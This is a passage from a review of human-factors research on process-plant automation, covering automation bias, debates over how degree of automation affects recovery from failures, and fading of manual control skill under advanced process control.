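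During training, Bahner and colleagues exposed half their students to two faults that the aid failed to detect, and only warned the other half that failures were possible. When the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced the failures in training. At the second missed fault the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the warned group had learned from the first.

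None of this protected them against wrong advice. By the time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, all the students had worked through at least two faults that it had missed, yet 74% still followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students whose training included failures had learned to watch the plant when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Operators who rehearse only the loss of their advisory system may therefore be unprepared for a wrong diagnosis.

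Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. The warnings in these experiments did not prevent it. First-hand experience of a wrong diagnosis seems to help more, although two of the 44 students with that experience were still misled.

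### AI decision support in a simulated control room

Researchers in Dublin and Turin have tested AI advice on a task much closer to chemical plant work (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). Forty-seven graduate students of chemical engineering each ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The pressure control on the methanol tank failed in the first scenario, the nitrogen supply valve failed in the second, and a temperature control failed in the third, setting off a flood of alarms. All the students had procedures on the screen, and one of the two groups also had a panel of AI suggestions.

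The AI used an influence diagram rather than a language model. The diagram was a network of probabilities built from expert knowledge of the plant, and the AI used it to work out the likely fault and display the steps to take. Where a step required an exact valve setting, a controller based on reinforcement learning supplied the number. The influence diagram also gave a range for each setting, and the panel displayed the controller's number only if it fell within that range. This check would catch an absurd valve setting, but probably not a wrong diagnosis, because the same diagram identifies the fault and sets the range.

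Students with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and reported a lower workload. The final outcome, which could range from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, was nearly the same in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, the AI increased situation awareness, but the detailed results show lower scores for the AI group. The lower scores are plausible because eye tracking showed that these students focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures during critical alarms.

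The trial could not measure automation bias because the plant developed faults but the AI's advice was never wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested valve settings as ideal and measured poor performance by how far a student's settings differed from them, so a student who copied every number without thinking would have scored very well. To test automation bias, the researchers would have to make the panel show a sound valve as the cause of a fault and see who noticed. The lower awareness scores are a good reason to run that test, because an operator needs some grasp of the plant's state to notice that the advice doesn't fit it.

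The wider experiment had 92 participants, mostly master's students, in four groups. Two groups had paper procedures, one with unranked alarms and the other with alarms ranked by priority. A third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both the procedure and the AI, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

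This is the opposite of automation bias. The Turin participants did not defer to people either. When a supervisor told them in the third scenario to concentrate on the reactor alarm, none of them did so exclusively. They had an hour of training, three scenarios and a written procedure beside the AI's suggestions, whereas the AutoCAMS students relied on one aid for many faults and saw that it was right each time. How readily operators accept advice therefore seems to depend on their experience with it and on what other guidance they have. A trial in the first week after installation could miss a bias that develops over the following year.

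### Advice from language models

The aid in AutoCAMS gave only a diagnosis, but a language model can also give reasons. On the column, it might explain that the outlet valve has closed because the controller is responding to a falsely low reading. This coherent explanation gives an operator who might have been suspicious of the closed valve a reason to see the closure as support for the wrong diagnosis.

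*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that tested this directly. Its clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

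A suggested category was enough to mislead the radiologists, even though they had the image in front of them and the training to read it. Wrong advice can evidently do harm without a persuasive explanation. Experience helped, which is mildly encouraging for plants with veteran crews. But reading mammograms has little in common with handling a process upset, and a plant would be unlikely to keep an advisory system that was wrong 30% of the time.

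Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because their output is usually partly random. This may make failures harder to learn from. The students in AutoCAMS who had seen one wrong diagnosis knew which function of the aid to check, but a language model can be wrong about a valve one day and a pump the next week. The variation also makes testing harder, since a correct answer in a trial does not guarantee the same answer during a shift. Operators could ask twice and go to the raw readings if the diagnoses differ. Matching diagnoses would be only weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model may make the same mistake both times.

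### What explanations can and cannot do

Designers often propose transparency as the remedy, meaning information that helps the operator understand what the system is doing and why. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency considerably improved the accuracy of people working with automation. It also made them depend on the automation more, which is useful only when the automation is right.

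An explanation helps people reject wrong advice if it widens the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 50%. The gap is still 40 points, so the explanation has only made the advice more persuasive. If most advice is right, overall performance can still improve, so a study that reports only average performance may hide the rise in accepted errors.

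Pharmer and colleagues tested two forms of transparency on a task in which people steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students had an aid that recommended the right direction in 28 of 32 turns. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid weighed the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and the rules of navigation. The students steered more safely and followed the aid's advice more often than participants in an earlier experiment, who had followed only 71% of the advice from an aid that was right 87% of the time. The earlier participants' main problem was therefore rejecting good advice.

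The comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation. The earlier aid ignored the rules of navigation, which participants had learned, and the new one took them into account. People may have followed the new aid more often simply because its advice looked more sensible.

In the second experiment, half the participants saw an estimate of the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, but it brought no benefit. Wickens and colleagues had concluded from their 2015 experiment that aids should indicate when they are less certain, and many designers would consider that the natural safeguard. The estimate may not have helped because a confidence figure gives operators a reason to be careful without showing them what to check. On the column, "70% confident" is less useful than a note that the second gauge should read high if the diagnosis is correct, with the actual reading beside it.

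Such a line would make checking much easier, but operators could still glance at it and miss the mismatch, so they may also need a reason to slow down. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with an aid that carried out its own repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. People with this aid spent more time cross-checking the diagnosis than people who had to carry out the repair themselves. Agreeing quickly would not have sped up the repair, so they lost little by using the time to check. The finding is tentative, because the groups also faced different time pressure, and practice had strong effects. A fixed delay would do little harm on a column whose level is falling over several hours, but it could be dangerous on a reactor that is overheating.

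## Taking over when the automation fails

Like the level controller that hid a slow leak, other control loops can mask a fault until the valve has no further to move. Suppose a controller holds the pressure in the distillation column steady by adjusting a valve on the condenser's cooling water. More water condenses more vapour, which lowers the pressure. Then debris starts to clog a strainer in the water line. Let D be the cooling that the column needs, and C the cooling that the condenser would provide with the valve wide open. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening u, the controller keeps the pressure on target by settling at

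u = D/C

Suppose that C starts at twice D, and that the clogging reduces it by a tenth of D every hour.

| Hours since clogging began | Available cooling (C/D) | Valve opening | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% | On target |
| 5 | 1.5 | 67% | On target |
| 8 | 1.2 | 83% | On target |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100% | On target |
| 11 | 0.9 | 100% | Rising |

The pressure stays normal for ten hours while the column loses its spare cooling capacity, so the pressure alarm sounds only after the tenth hour. By hour 8, the condenser could no longer handle any disturbance that calls for over 20% more cooling.

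### From the alarm to a steady column

The operator has to notice the problem, work out what the automation was doing and what state the plant is now in, choose an action, and steady the process by hand. Operators go back and forth between these steps, but each takes time. They have to finish before the pressure reaches the limit at which the safety instrumented system cuts off the steam.

Here the alarm alerts the operator, but late. The cooling valve is already wide open, so the obvious response to high pressure, switching the controller to manual and opening the valve, can't increase cooling. Advanced process control may also still be running, and may be adding steam to keep the product pure. An operator who doesn't realise this could lower the steam set point, and the software would raise it again.

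The operator next needs to find out how far the problem extends. If the neighbouring units are also short of cooling water, a pump has probably failed. If only this column is short, the strainer is a more likely cause, and someone can go outside and open a bypass around it. Meanwhile, the operator can reduce the steam so there is less vapour to condense. This takes some judgement, because the rising vapour also holds liquid on the column's trays. If the operator reduces the steam too much, the liquid drains to the bottom and the level there rises.

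Returning the column to automatic control can cause another upset. The controller's integral term kept growing while the valve was fully open. Unless engineers have limited that growth, the controller will hold the valve open too long once the water returns, and the pressure will fall below its target.

An operator who had been holding the pressure by hand would have had to open the valve further every hour, and so would have noticed the fault well before the alarm. Missing that warning is part of the out-of-the-loop problem. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) analyses this problem and the fading of manual skill through a field study of nuclear turbine operators, who could start their turbine manually, in steps or automatically.

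### The case that more automation makes failures worse

Designers deciding how much work to automate need to know whether operators handle a failure worse when more of the work was automated. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and several colleagues argue that they do, and call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) says that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails. A higher degree of automation should therefore improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also reduce situation awareness and worsen performance after a failure.

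Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base this claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and scored a tie wherever a difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relation. They averaged tau across the experiments:

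| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task in routine running | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance on that task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on other tasks in routine running | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

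All five averages have the predicted sign, but the p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. The p-values would double in the more common two-tailed tests, and only the benefit in routine running would remain below the usual 0.05 threshold. The averages also measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, not how much, so an engineer can't convert a tau of −0.34 into seconds of delay or a human error probability.

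The awareness measure also combines questionnaires about the state of the system with errors such as following wrong advice, which the researchers took as signs of poor awareness. But the AutoCAMS experiments showed that people can follow wrong advice for several reasons.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only helps people interpret information with automation that also helps them choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 in routine running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Both came from the group that ran the AutoCAMS studies, and one was the experiment with three versions of the diagnostic aid. This is a reasonable basis for caution about automating decisions, but not for a general rule about the level of automation at which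 the danger begins.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. The other four, listed in a table in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, used commercial pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel. Of these, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings is an obvious drawback.

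### A test with professional crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim on licensed nuclear operators, using data from a full-scope simulator (one that replicates a whole control room and plant) at Halden. Eight crews of three carried out procedures with a computerised support system at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual work.

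Each scenario began with a routine test of the reactor's pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the large relief valves followed. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor made the relief system operate again, which exposed the same fault. The stuck valve and the disturbance varied between scenarios. Some crews found the block valve solution, while others tried less productive approaches or never solved the problem.

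The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how fast or how well crews handled the fault, or on their workload. Situation awareness was better at higher degrees of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning had found similar evidence in an earlier analysis of four Halden studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers used performance data, video, interviews and the judgement of process experts to look for moments when an operator was out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases but concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent. The study was exploratory, so it provides weaker evidence than a direct comparison between degrees of automation.

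Another of the four studies casts doubt on whether anyone can measure how automated a real plant is. Experts had ranked six realistic scenarios by level of automation. The researchers then tried to reproduce that ranking from records of what the controllers, protection systems and operators had done. They could get almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. Comparing two versions of one aid is therefore much easier than deciding whether one refinery is more automated than another.

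### The reply, point by point

One of Wickens and colleagues' five objections to the Halden experiment was that the procedure system itself never failed. A relief valve failed instead, and a more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. For a proper test, they wanted the system to disappear or give wrong information. This is a strong objection to any claim that the experiment refuted the lumberjack effect. However, the stuck valve stopped the procedure system from continuing, so the crews did have to deal with stalled automation. Refinery operators are likely to meet this situation too, when a sequence stops because a piece of equipment has not responded.

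They also criticised the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge alone cannot easily explain the rise, because every crew worked at all four degrees of automation. Even so, the ratings are weak evidence of whether operators knew the current state of the plant, which they need to know to take over.

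The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improves routine work but worsens the handling of failures. Performance after a failure can still be compared across the four degrees of automation, however. In the first of Halden's two procedure experiments, the participants, who were mostly engineers working alone, did routine work more efficiently with more automated procedures and handled failures no worse. But they did not have to use the procedure system, and the researchers wanted more sensitive measures.

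Eight crews may also have been too few. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. The study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), where they added data from two more scenarios. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94% and again found no effect on response time or task performance. A large effect is therefore unlikely in these scenarios, but the result does not show how crews would respond to a failure that the scenarios did not include.

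Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, and the difference was statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with the issue in dispute. The difference may partly reflect unfamiliarity with a new system, and people can find a task harder without doing it worse. But plant managers who got such reports from their own crews would be unwise to dismiss them just because response times had not yet changed.

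The Halden experiment gives good reason not to apply the student results directly to trained crews with written procedures. It doesn't show that such crews would cope equally well if the automation gave wrong information or suddenly disappeared. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt, more generally, that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Their caution makes sense when applied to a single law covering every kind of automation, but designers still need some estimate for the system they are about to install.

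### A mock chemical plant

An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory comes closer to process work than most of those in the meta-analysis, although it did not use professional crews. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes how 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had experience as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant. The participants had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range while customers changed their orders and pumps developed faults. In some faults the automation failed and the participant had to override it. In others a pump slowly lost flow without explicit indication.

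Each participant trained for a day and then worked for four days with four kinds of control. Under manual control, the participant made every adjustment. Under intermediate automation, the system proposed a correction when a reading was about to go out of range and applied it if the participant agreed. Under adaptable automation, the participant chose which sections of the plant to hand over to the system. Under automatic control, the system ran everything unless the participant stepped in. The researchers measured how many seconds per minute at least one reading was out of range.

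| Control | Minute before an order changed | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 s | 8.0 s | 5.8 s | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 s | 6.7 s | 7.0 s | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 s | 2.2 s | 11.9 s | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 16.7 s | 0.13 |

The order reversed when a fault occurred, as the lumberjack effect predicts. This happened even though many of the faults were in a pump rather than in the automation, so the choice of fault does not fully explain why Halden found no such effect. The kind of work the automation did may matter more. The Idaho automation continuously adjusted pumps and valves, whereas the Halden system helped crews through a procedure whose steps they could follow.

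Compared with manual control, automatic control increased the time out of range by 10.9 seconds after a fault but reduced it by 5.7 seconds in each minute of normal running. Two minutes of normal running therefore offset the extra time after a fault. As with the valve adjustments at Yokkaichi, whether the benefit outweighs the harm then depends on what a slow takeover can cause.

These figures can't serve as error rates for a refinery. Individuals differed widely, averaging between 2 and 35 seconds out of range after a fault. The group improved from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Participants also faced two faults in every 20-minute session, far more often than a refinery operator would.

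### What counts as an automation failure

Part of the dispute over Halden was about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue that very narrow and very broad definitions both weaken research on how people respond to failures. They distinguish elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks down, from systemic failures, in which its interaction with the rest of the plant goes wrong.

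If the column's pressure controller loses power and the cooling valve stops moving, the failure is elementary. The condenser still works, so an operator can restore control by moving the valve by hand. The clogged strainer causes a systemic failure. The controller works as designed, which hides the fault until the valve is wide open. Manual control does not solve this problem, because the operator has no more cooling water than the controller had.

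*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists other systemic failures. Faulty sensors can give a working controller wrong readings, and two automatic systems can work against each other. Automation can also operate outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, a learning controller trained on a simulator with a clean condenser might do so as the real condenser clogs. Skraaning's own example is the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

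The full classification also includes breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as hidden modes of operation, and human or organisational slips, such as poor training. These categories overlap. An operator may misunderstand a controller because of poor training, an overly complicated design, or both. An investigator who has to choose one category could blame the operator for a design problem.

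In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) sort failures into four classes according to how people and automation interact, drawing on the distinction between acting from practised skill, following a rule and reasoning from knowledge. This could help trainers, since a stopped valve may need only a practised response, while the clogged strainer requires the operator to reason about the plant. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the display shows people, both when automation fails and when it works as designed but still leads to an accident. This advice is sensible for the strainer, because no part of the controller has failed. But designers still need a list of possible failures to know what the display should show.

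None of these classifications shows that operators respond differently to different kinds of failure. Halden planned experiments to test whether they do. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular nuclear reactor, in which operators work alone. In its scenarios, automation hides process faults, works towards its own goals without information about the faults, or works against other automatic systems. The experiments are meant to measure the effect on performance and safety, and to test ways of helping operators. The programme is scheduled to run to 2026, but Halden does not appear to have published results yet. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) expects the level of automation to greatly affect operators' tasks in these reactors, but notes a lack of reliable operating experience.

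### Keeping the operator ready

Intermediate automation is the remedy with the clearest support in the Idaho experiment. Participants who had to approve each correction responded to faults almost as well as those in manual control, and had no more safety shutdowns. But they lost much of the benefit of full automation when orders changed. Adaptable automation, which lets people decide what to hand over, was meant to avoid this compromise. It performed almost as well as full automation in ordinary running, but participants took much longer to recover from faults than with intermediate automation. An earlier Idaho experiment, with 101 students, had found no difference between the two.

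How the system asks for approval may also matter. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* compared two arrangements in a simulated nuclear emergency run by students. In one, the automation waited for approval before acting, and in the other it acted unless the person intervened. The second arrangement was more automated but did not make the job feel easier, and students rated its time pressure at 28 out of 100, compared with 19 for the first. The experiment did not include a takeover, so it cannot show which arrangement leaves people better prepared for one.

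Better displays are an alternative that need not slow down routine work, but it is unclear how much they help when automation fails. Wickens's 2021 talk covers an air traffic control experiment on the benefits of making an imperfect aid more transparent. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from breakdowns, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. In the Idaho plant, participants recovered more slowly after faults under automatic control, even though all four kinds of control displayed the same process readings, with trends and visual alarms.

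A display can do more of the interpretation for the operator. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends telling people what the automation is set to achieve, whether it is nearing a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. The most useful addition to the column's display would be the spare cooling as a fraction of what the column needs, which the display can calculate from the valve opening, u, as 1/u − 1. This reserve is 60% after four hours of clogging and 50% after five, so the operator could correctly predict that it will run out in five more hours.

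Extrapolating the valve position in a straight line would overestimate the time left. Between the fourth and fifth hours the valve opens from 62.5% to 66.7%, which suggests that eight hours remain. The valve moves faster as the strainer clogs, so the operator would have three hours less. An alarm on the falling reserve could alert the operator while the pressure is still normal and there is time to clear the strainer. If the operator still has to cut the steam, judging how far and how fast will take practice, which the display can't provide.

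## How manual control skill fades and what restores it

Suppose the operator of the column with the clogged strainer cuts the steam too far and upsets the level at the bottom. A trainer reviewing the shift might find that this operator handled many such upsets years ago but has since lost the skill. Another operator might make the same mistake because they joined after the company installed advanced process control (APC) and never learned to steady the column without it. A third might be able to steady the column but not know that the condenser had no spare cooling left.

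Only the operator who once had the skill and lost it has skill fade, which refresher training might reverse. The newcomer never learned the skill and needs initial training, which takes much longer. The operator who didn't know about the condenser needs better information, which practice with the steam valve won't provide. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* likewise lists the decay of manual skill separately from the loss of situation awareness.

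A simulator can help tell these cases apart. The trainer describes the exact state of a simulated column and asks the operator to steady it. An operator who succeeds probably lacked information on the day. One who fails at first but improves within a few attempts has probably lost access to an old skill, and one who needs weeks of practice probably never had it.

### Why unused skills become hard to recall

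The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed that a learned skill stays in long-term memory but people lose access to it. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) apply this idea, the New Theory of Disuse, to process control. The decline is in retrieval strength, which is how easily someone can call up the skill at a given moment. Using one memory strengthens access to it and weakens access to competing memories. An operator who deals with pump alarms every day and starts up the column once a year will therefore recall the pump routine more easily than the start-up procedure. Familiar cues also aid recall, so new displays installed since the last start-up can make the old procedure harder to remember.

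If the theory is right, people who seem to have forgotten a task should relearn it much faster than beginners learn it. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) trained 76 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which produces purified gas if students follow the steps correctly. Students who had no further practice produced about 359 litres in a run at the end of training, but only about 138 litres on their first attempt two weeks later. Those who had practised in between produced about 267 litres on that attempt. By the third attempt, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups.

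Such a quick recovery fits the idea of lost access. It helps a crew that can make a few attempts on a simulator first more than one that has to restart a real column right away.

Procedures usually fade faster than skills that people practise continuously, such as steering. Klostermann and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 58 documents and found more rapid loss in tasks with many steps that people must perform in a fixed order and on time. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an operator has a 95% chance of getting each of 13 steps right, and that a slip at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of a faultless start-up is then

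0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

A small loss of memory at each step of a start-up procedure is enough to spoil half the start-ups. A driver whose steering has become slightly less precise sees the car drift and corrects it, so the car's path is only slightly less steady. Drivers also make thousands of these corrections in an ordinary week, while an operator may go through the procedure only a few times in a career.

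Steadying a column by hand lies between the two. The operator can see the result of each move and correct it, as a driver does, but the result may take half an hour to appear, and something else may have changed by then. Most operators of automated columns also get little practice. So the fact that well-practised steering skill lasts is weak evidence that operators will keep their skill at controlling a column by hand.

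Plants have written start-up procedures, so operators rely less on memory. In these experiments the researchers tested students without the manual, so the results probably overstate the mistakes a crew would make with the procedure at hand. However, a crew in an upset may have no time to read, and a procedure can rarely specify how fast to cut the steam when an unknown fraction of the cooling has been lost.

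### Skill loss under advanced process control

For well over a decade, people in the process industries suspected that advanced process control (APC) was eroding operators' skills, but they had no data. Some companies switched it off for a week at a time to counter this. In 2020 the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of companies and academics, paid for a study by James Henry, a chemical engineer at Lamar University in Texas. Lamar University's *Dr. James Henry awarded $141K for industry research* (2020) puts the grant at $83,623. The results come from an interview with David Strobhar, the Center's founder, in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023).

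Henry's engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter components from a heavier liquid. They then worked with APC on for different lengths of time.

| Time with APC on continuously | Performance, according to Strobhar |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% accuracy |
| One week | A loss of about 10% of skill |
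| Two weeks | About 30% accuracy |
| Three to six weeks | No further loss |

The drop is large, but its timing is odd. The students lost about 10% of their skill after one week and about 50% after two, whereas losing the same fraction each week would have produced a 19% loss after two. Forgetting usually slows with time, but here it sped up and then stopped. There may be a real threshold between the first and second weeks, but differences between the groups of students could produce the same pattern. Strobhar does not give the number of students, the spread of their scores or the definition of accuracy, so the two-week figure is a poor basis for a training schedule.

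The plateau is also hard to interpret. The remaining 30% could be skill that doesn't fade, or it could be what any engineering student who understands distillation would score by making sensible guesses. Scores from untrained students would show which is true.

Boredom may also explain some of the loss. A student who has watched APC run a column for two weeks has had very little to do, so their attention may have wandered, and a refresher course would not cure that. Henry was also using a simulated debutaniser from the control-system supplier Emerson (2021) to study whether people with too little to do respond worse when something happens.

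Strobhar expects real operators to perform better than the students but to show much the same pattern of loss. It is plausible that operators would also lose skill, but the amount could be quite different. The students had reached only 60% accuracy after three weeks of training, and Klostermann and colleagues found that people retain more of a skill the better they first learned it.

Operators also get some practice by accident, because APC is often off. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a survey in which it was on 86% of the time and a study of ethylene plants in which it was on 77% of the time. That leaves 51 to 84 days a year without it. These are averages, though, and may combine units where operators have given up on the software with units where it almost never stops. Operators are most likely to lose their skill on the units where it almost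 never stops.

Henry hoped to check the results against alarm records and logs of operators' actions from industrial plants. Such records could show whether operators make more corrections, or take longer to steady a unit, when APC drops out after a long run than after a short one. Neither that comparison nor the full report on the student experiment appears to be public. The study makes skill loss under APC more credible but does not give a rate that a refinery could use.

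### Experiments with refresher training

Frank and Kluge compared three kinds of refresher in three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. They used the simulated waste-water plant from the study by Kluge, Silbert and colleagues. The basic start-up had 13 steps, such as setting the flow through a valve, waiting until a tank held 200 litres, and switching on a heater. In the first experiment, the order of the steps was always the same. In the second, the final steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, students had to do another short sequence whenever one tank's level passed a limit. They had three or four minutes for all this and also had to report a different tank's level every 50 seconds.

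In week 1, the students practised four start-ups with a manual and then did four without it. In week 2, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The skill-test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The symbolic rehearsal group did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a start-up sequence, without running the plant.

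In week 3, every student had to start the plant without help. The researchers measured each student's mistakes on the first attempt as a share of all possible mistakes. They analysed 226 of the 240 students, leaving out those who had never reached the required output in training.

| Refresher in week 2 | Fixed order | Order depends on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
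| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

At the end of training, the students who later had no refresher had made 11%, 25% and 27% of the possible mistakes. Comparing these figures with their later results overstates how much they forgot, because the training figures come from each student's best run out of four and the later ones from a single attempt. This difference does not affect the comparison between the groups in week 3, when the practice group made the lowest share of mistakes every time.

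With the three experiments combined, students who had a refresher made clearly fewer mistakes than those who had none. Practice was clearly better than the skill test, which was about as effective as symbolic rehearsal. In the second experiment alone, the advantage of having any refresher was not statistically significant, because only practice made much difference.

Frank and Kluge did not find the testing effect, which would have led many psychologists to expect the skill test to do better. In experiments with word lists and textbook passages, people who try to recall the material often remember it longer than people who study it again. Frank and Kluge suggest that the effect may be weaker for tasks that keep changing as the person works on them. But the practice group started the plant four times in its refresher and the skill-test group only once, so the amount of practice could account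 for the result. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of start-ups.

The results for gas production are less clear. In the second experiment, the skill-test group averaged 160 litres and the practice group 106, although the difference was not significant. Students who had done symbolic rehearsal averaged less than one litre. Error counts weight every mistake equally, but a single wrong step can ruin a run. A plant would need to know which steps matter most before using error counts to choose a refresher.

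For a plant that already has a simulator, repeated practice looks like a better use of half an hour than the skill test. Frank and Kluge conclude that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they report that each kind of refresher took about 30 minutes. The test also required an experimenter for every student, while four students could practise together.

### Knowledge tests and stress

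In the experiment by Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, the refresher nearly doubled output on the first attempt but made no detectable difference to scores on a written test about the plant and the procedure. Students took that test after five start-ups, which may have revived everyone's knowledge. The result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that an operator could pass a company's annual written exam and still make a poor first attempt at the task.

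The same experiment tested the effects of stress. Shortly before the final start-up, half the students had to give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17, on camera, in front of two evaluators who gave them no encouragement. Saliva samples confirmed that their stress hormones had risen. Their output was no worse, but they were more likely to forget to report the tank level.

| Group | Tank levels reported, out of 3 |
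|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 3.0 |
| Refresher and stress | 2.4 |
| No refresher, no stress | 2.1 |
| No refresher, stress | 1.6 |

Stress lowered both groups' performance by about half a report, so the refresher did not make students more resistant to it. But students who had the refresher started from a higher level, and under stress they still did better than calm students without one. An operator restarting a real column with a manager looking on might likewise get through the main sequence but stop watching everything else. The stress in the experiment came before the task rather than during it, and nobody could get hurt, so a real emergency might well have a larger effect.

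### Longer gaps and people from industry

Frank and Kluge warn against applying their results to gaps of months or years, which are normal between start-ups on a continuous plant. The experiments covered by Klostermann and colleagues had gaps of less than a week to three years. The average was 17 weeks, with a standard deviation of 28 weeks, so a few long gaps must have pulled the average up. Only 28% of the documents concerned the process industries, and almost as many were military.

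Longer gaps generally led to greater losses. Experience slowed the loss but did not prevent it. People with greater mental ability learned more during training but then seemed to lose skill at the same rate as others, so hiring more able operators would not remove the need for refreshers. Even small refreshers helped in several areas. In one study, however, the skill that declined most, despite practice, was simple and standardised, and operators had more experience with it than with any other. A training manager who chooses which skills to refresh by intuition could easily choose the wrong ones.

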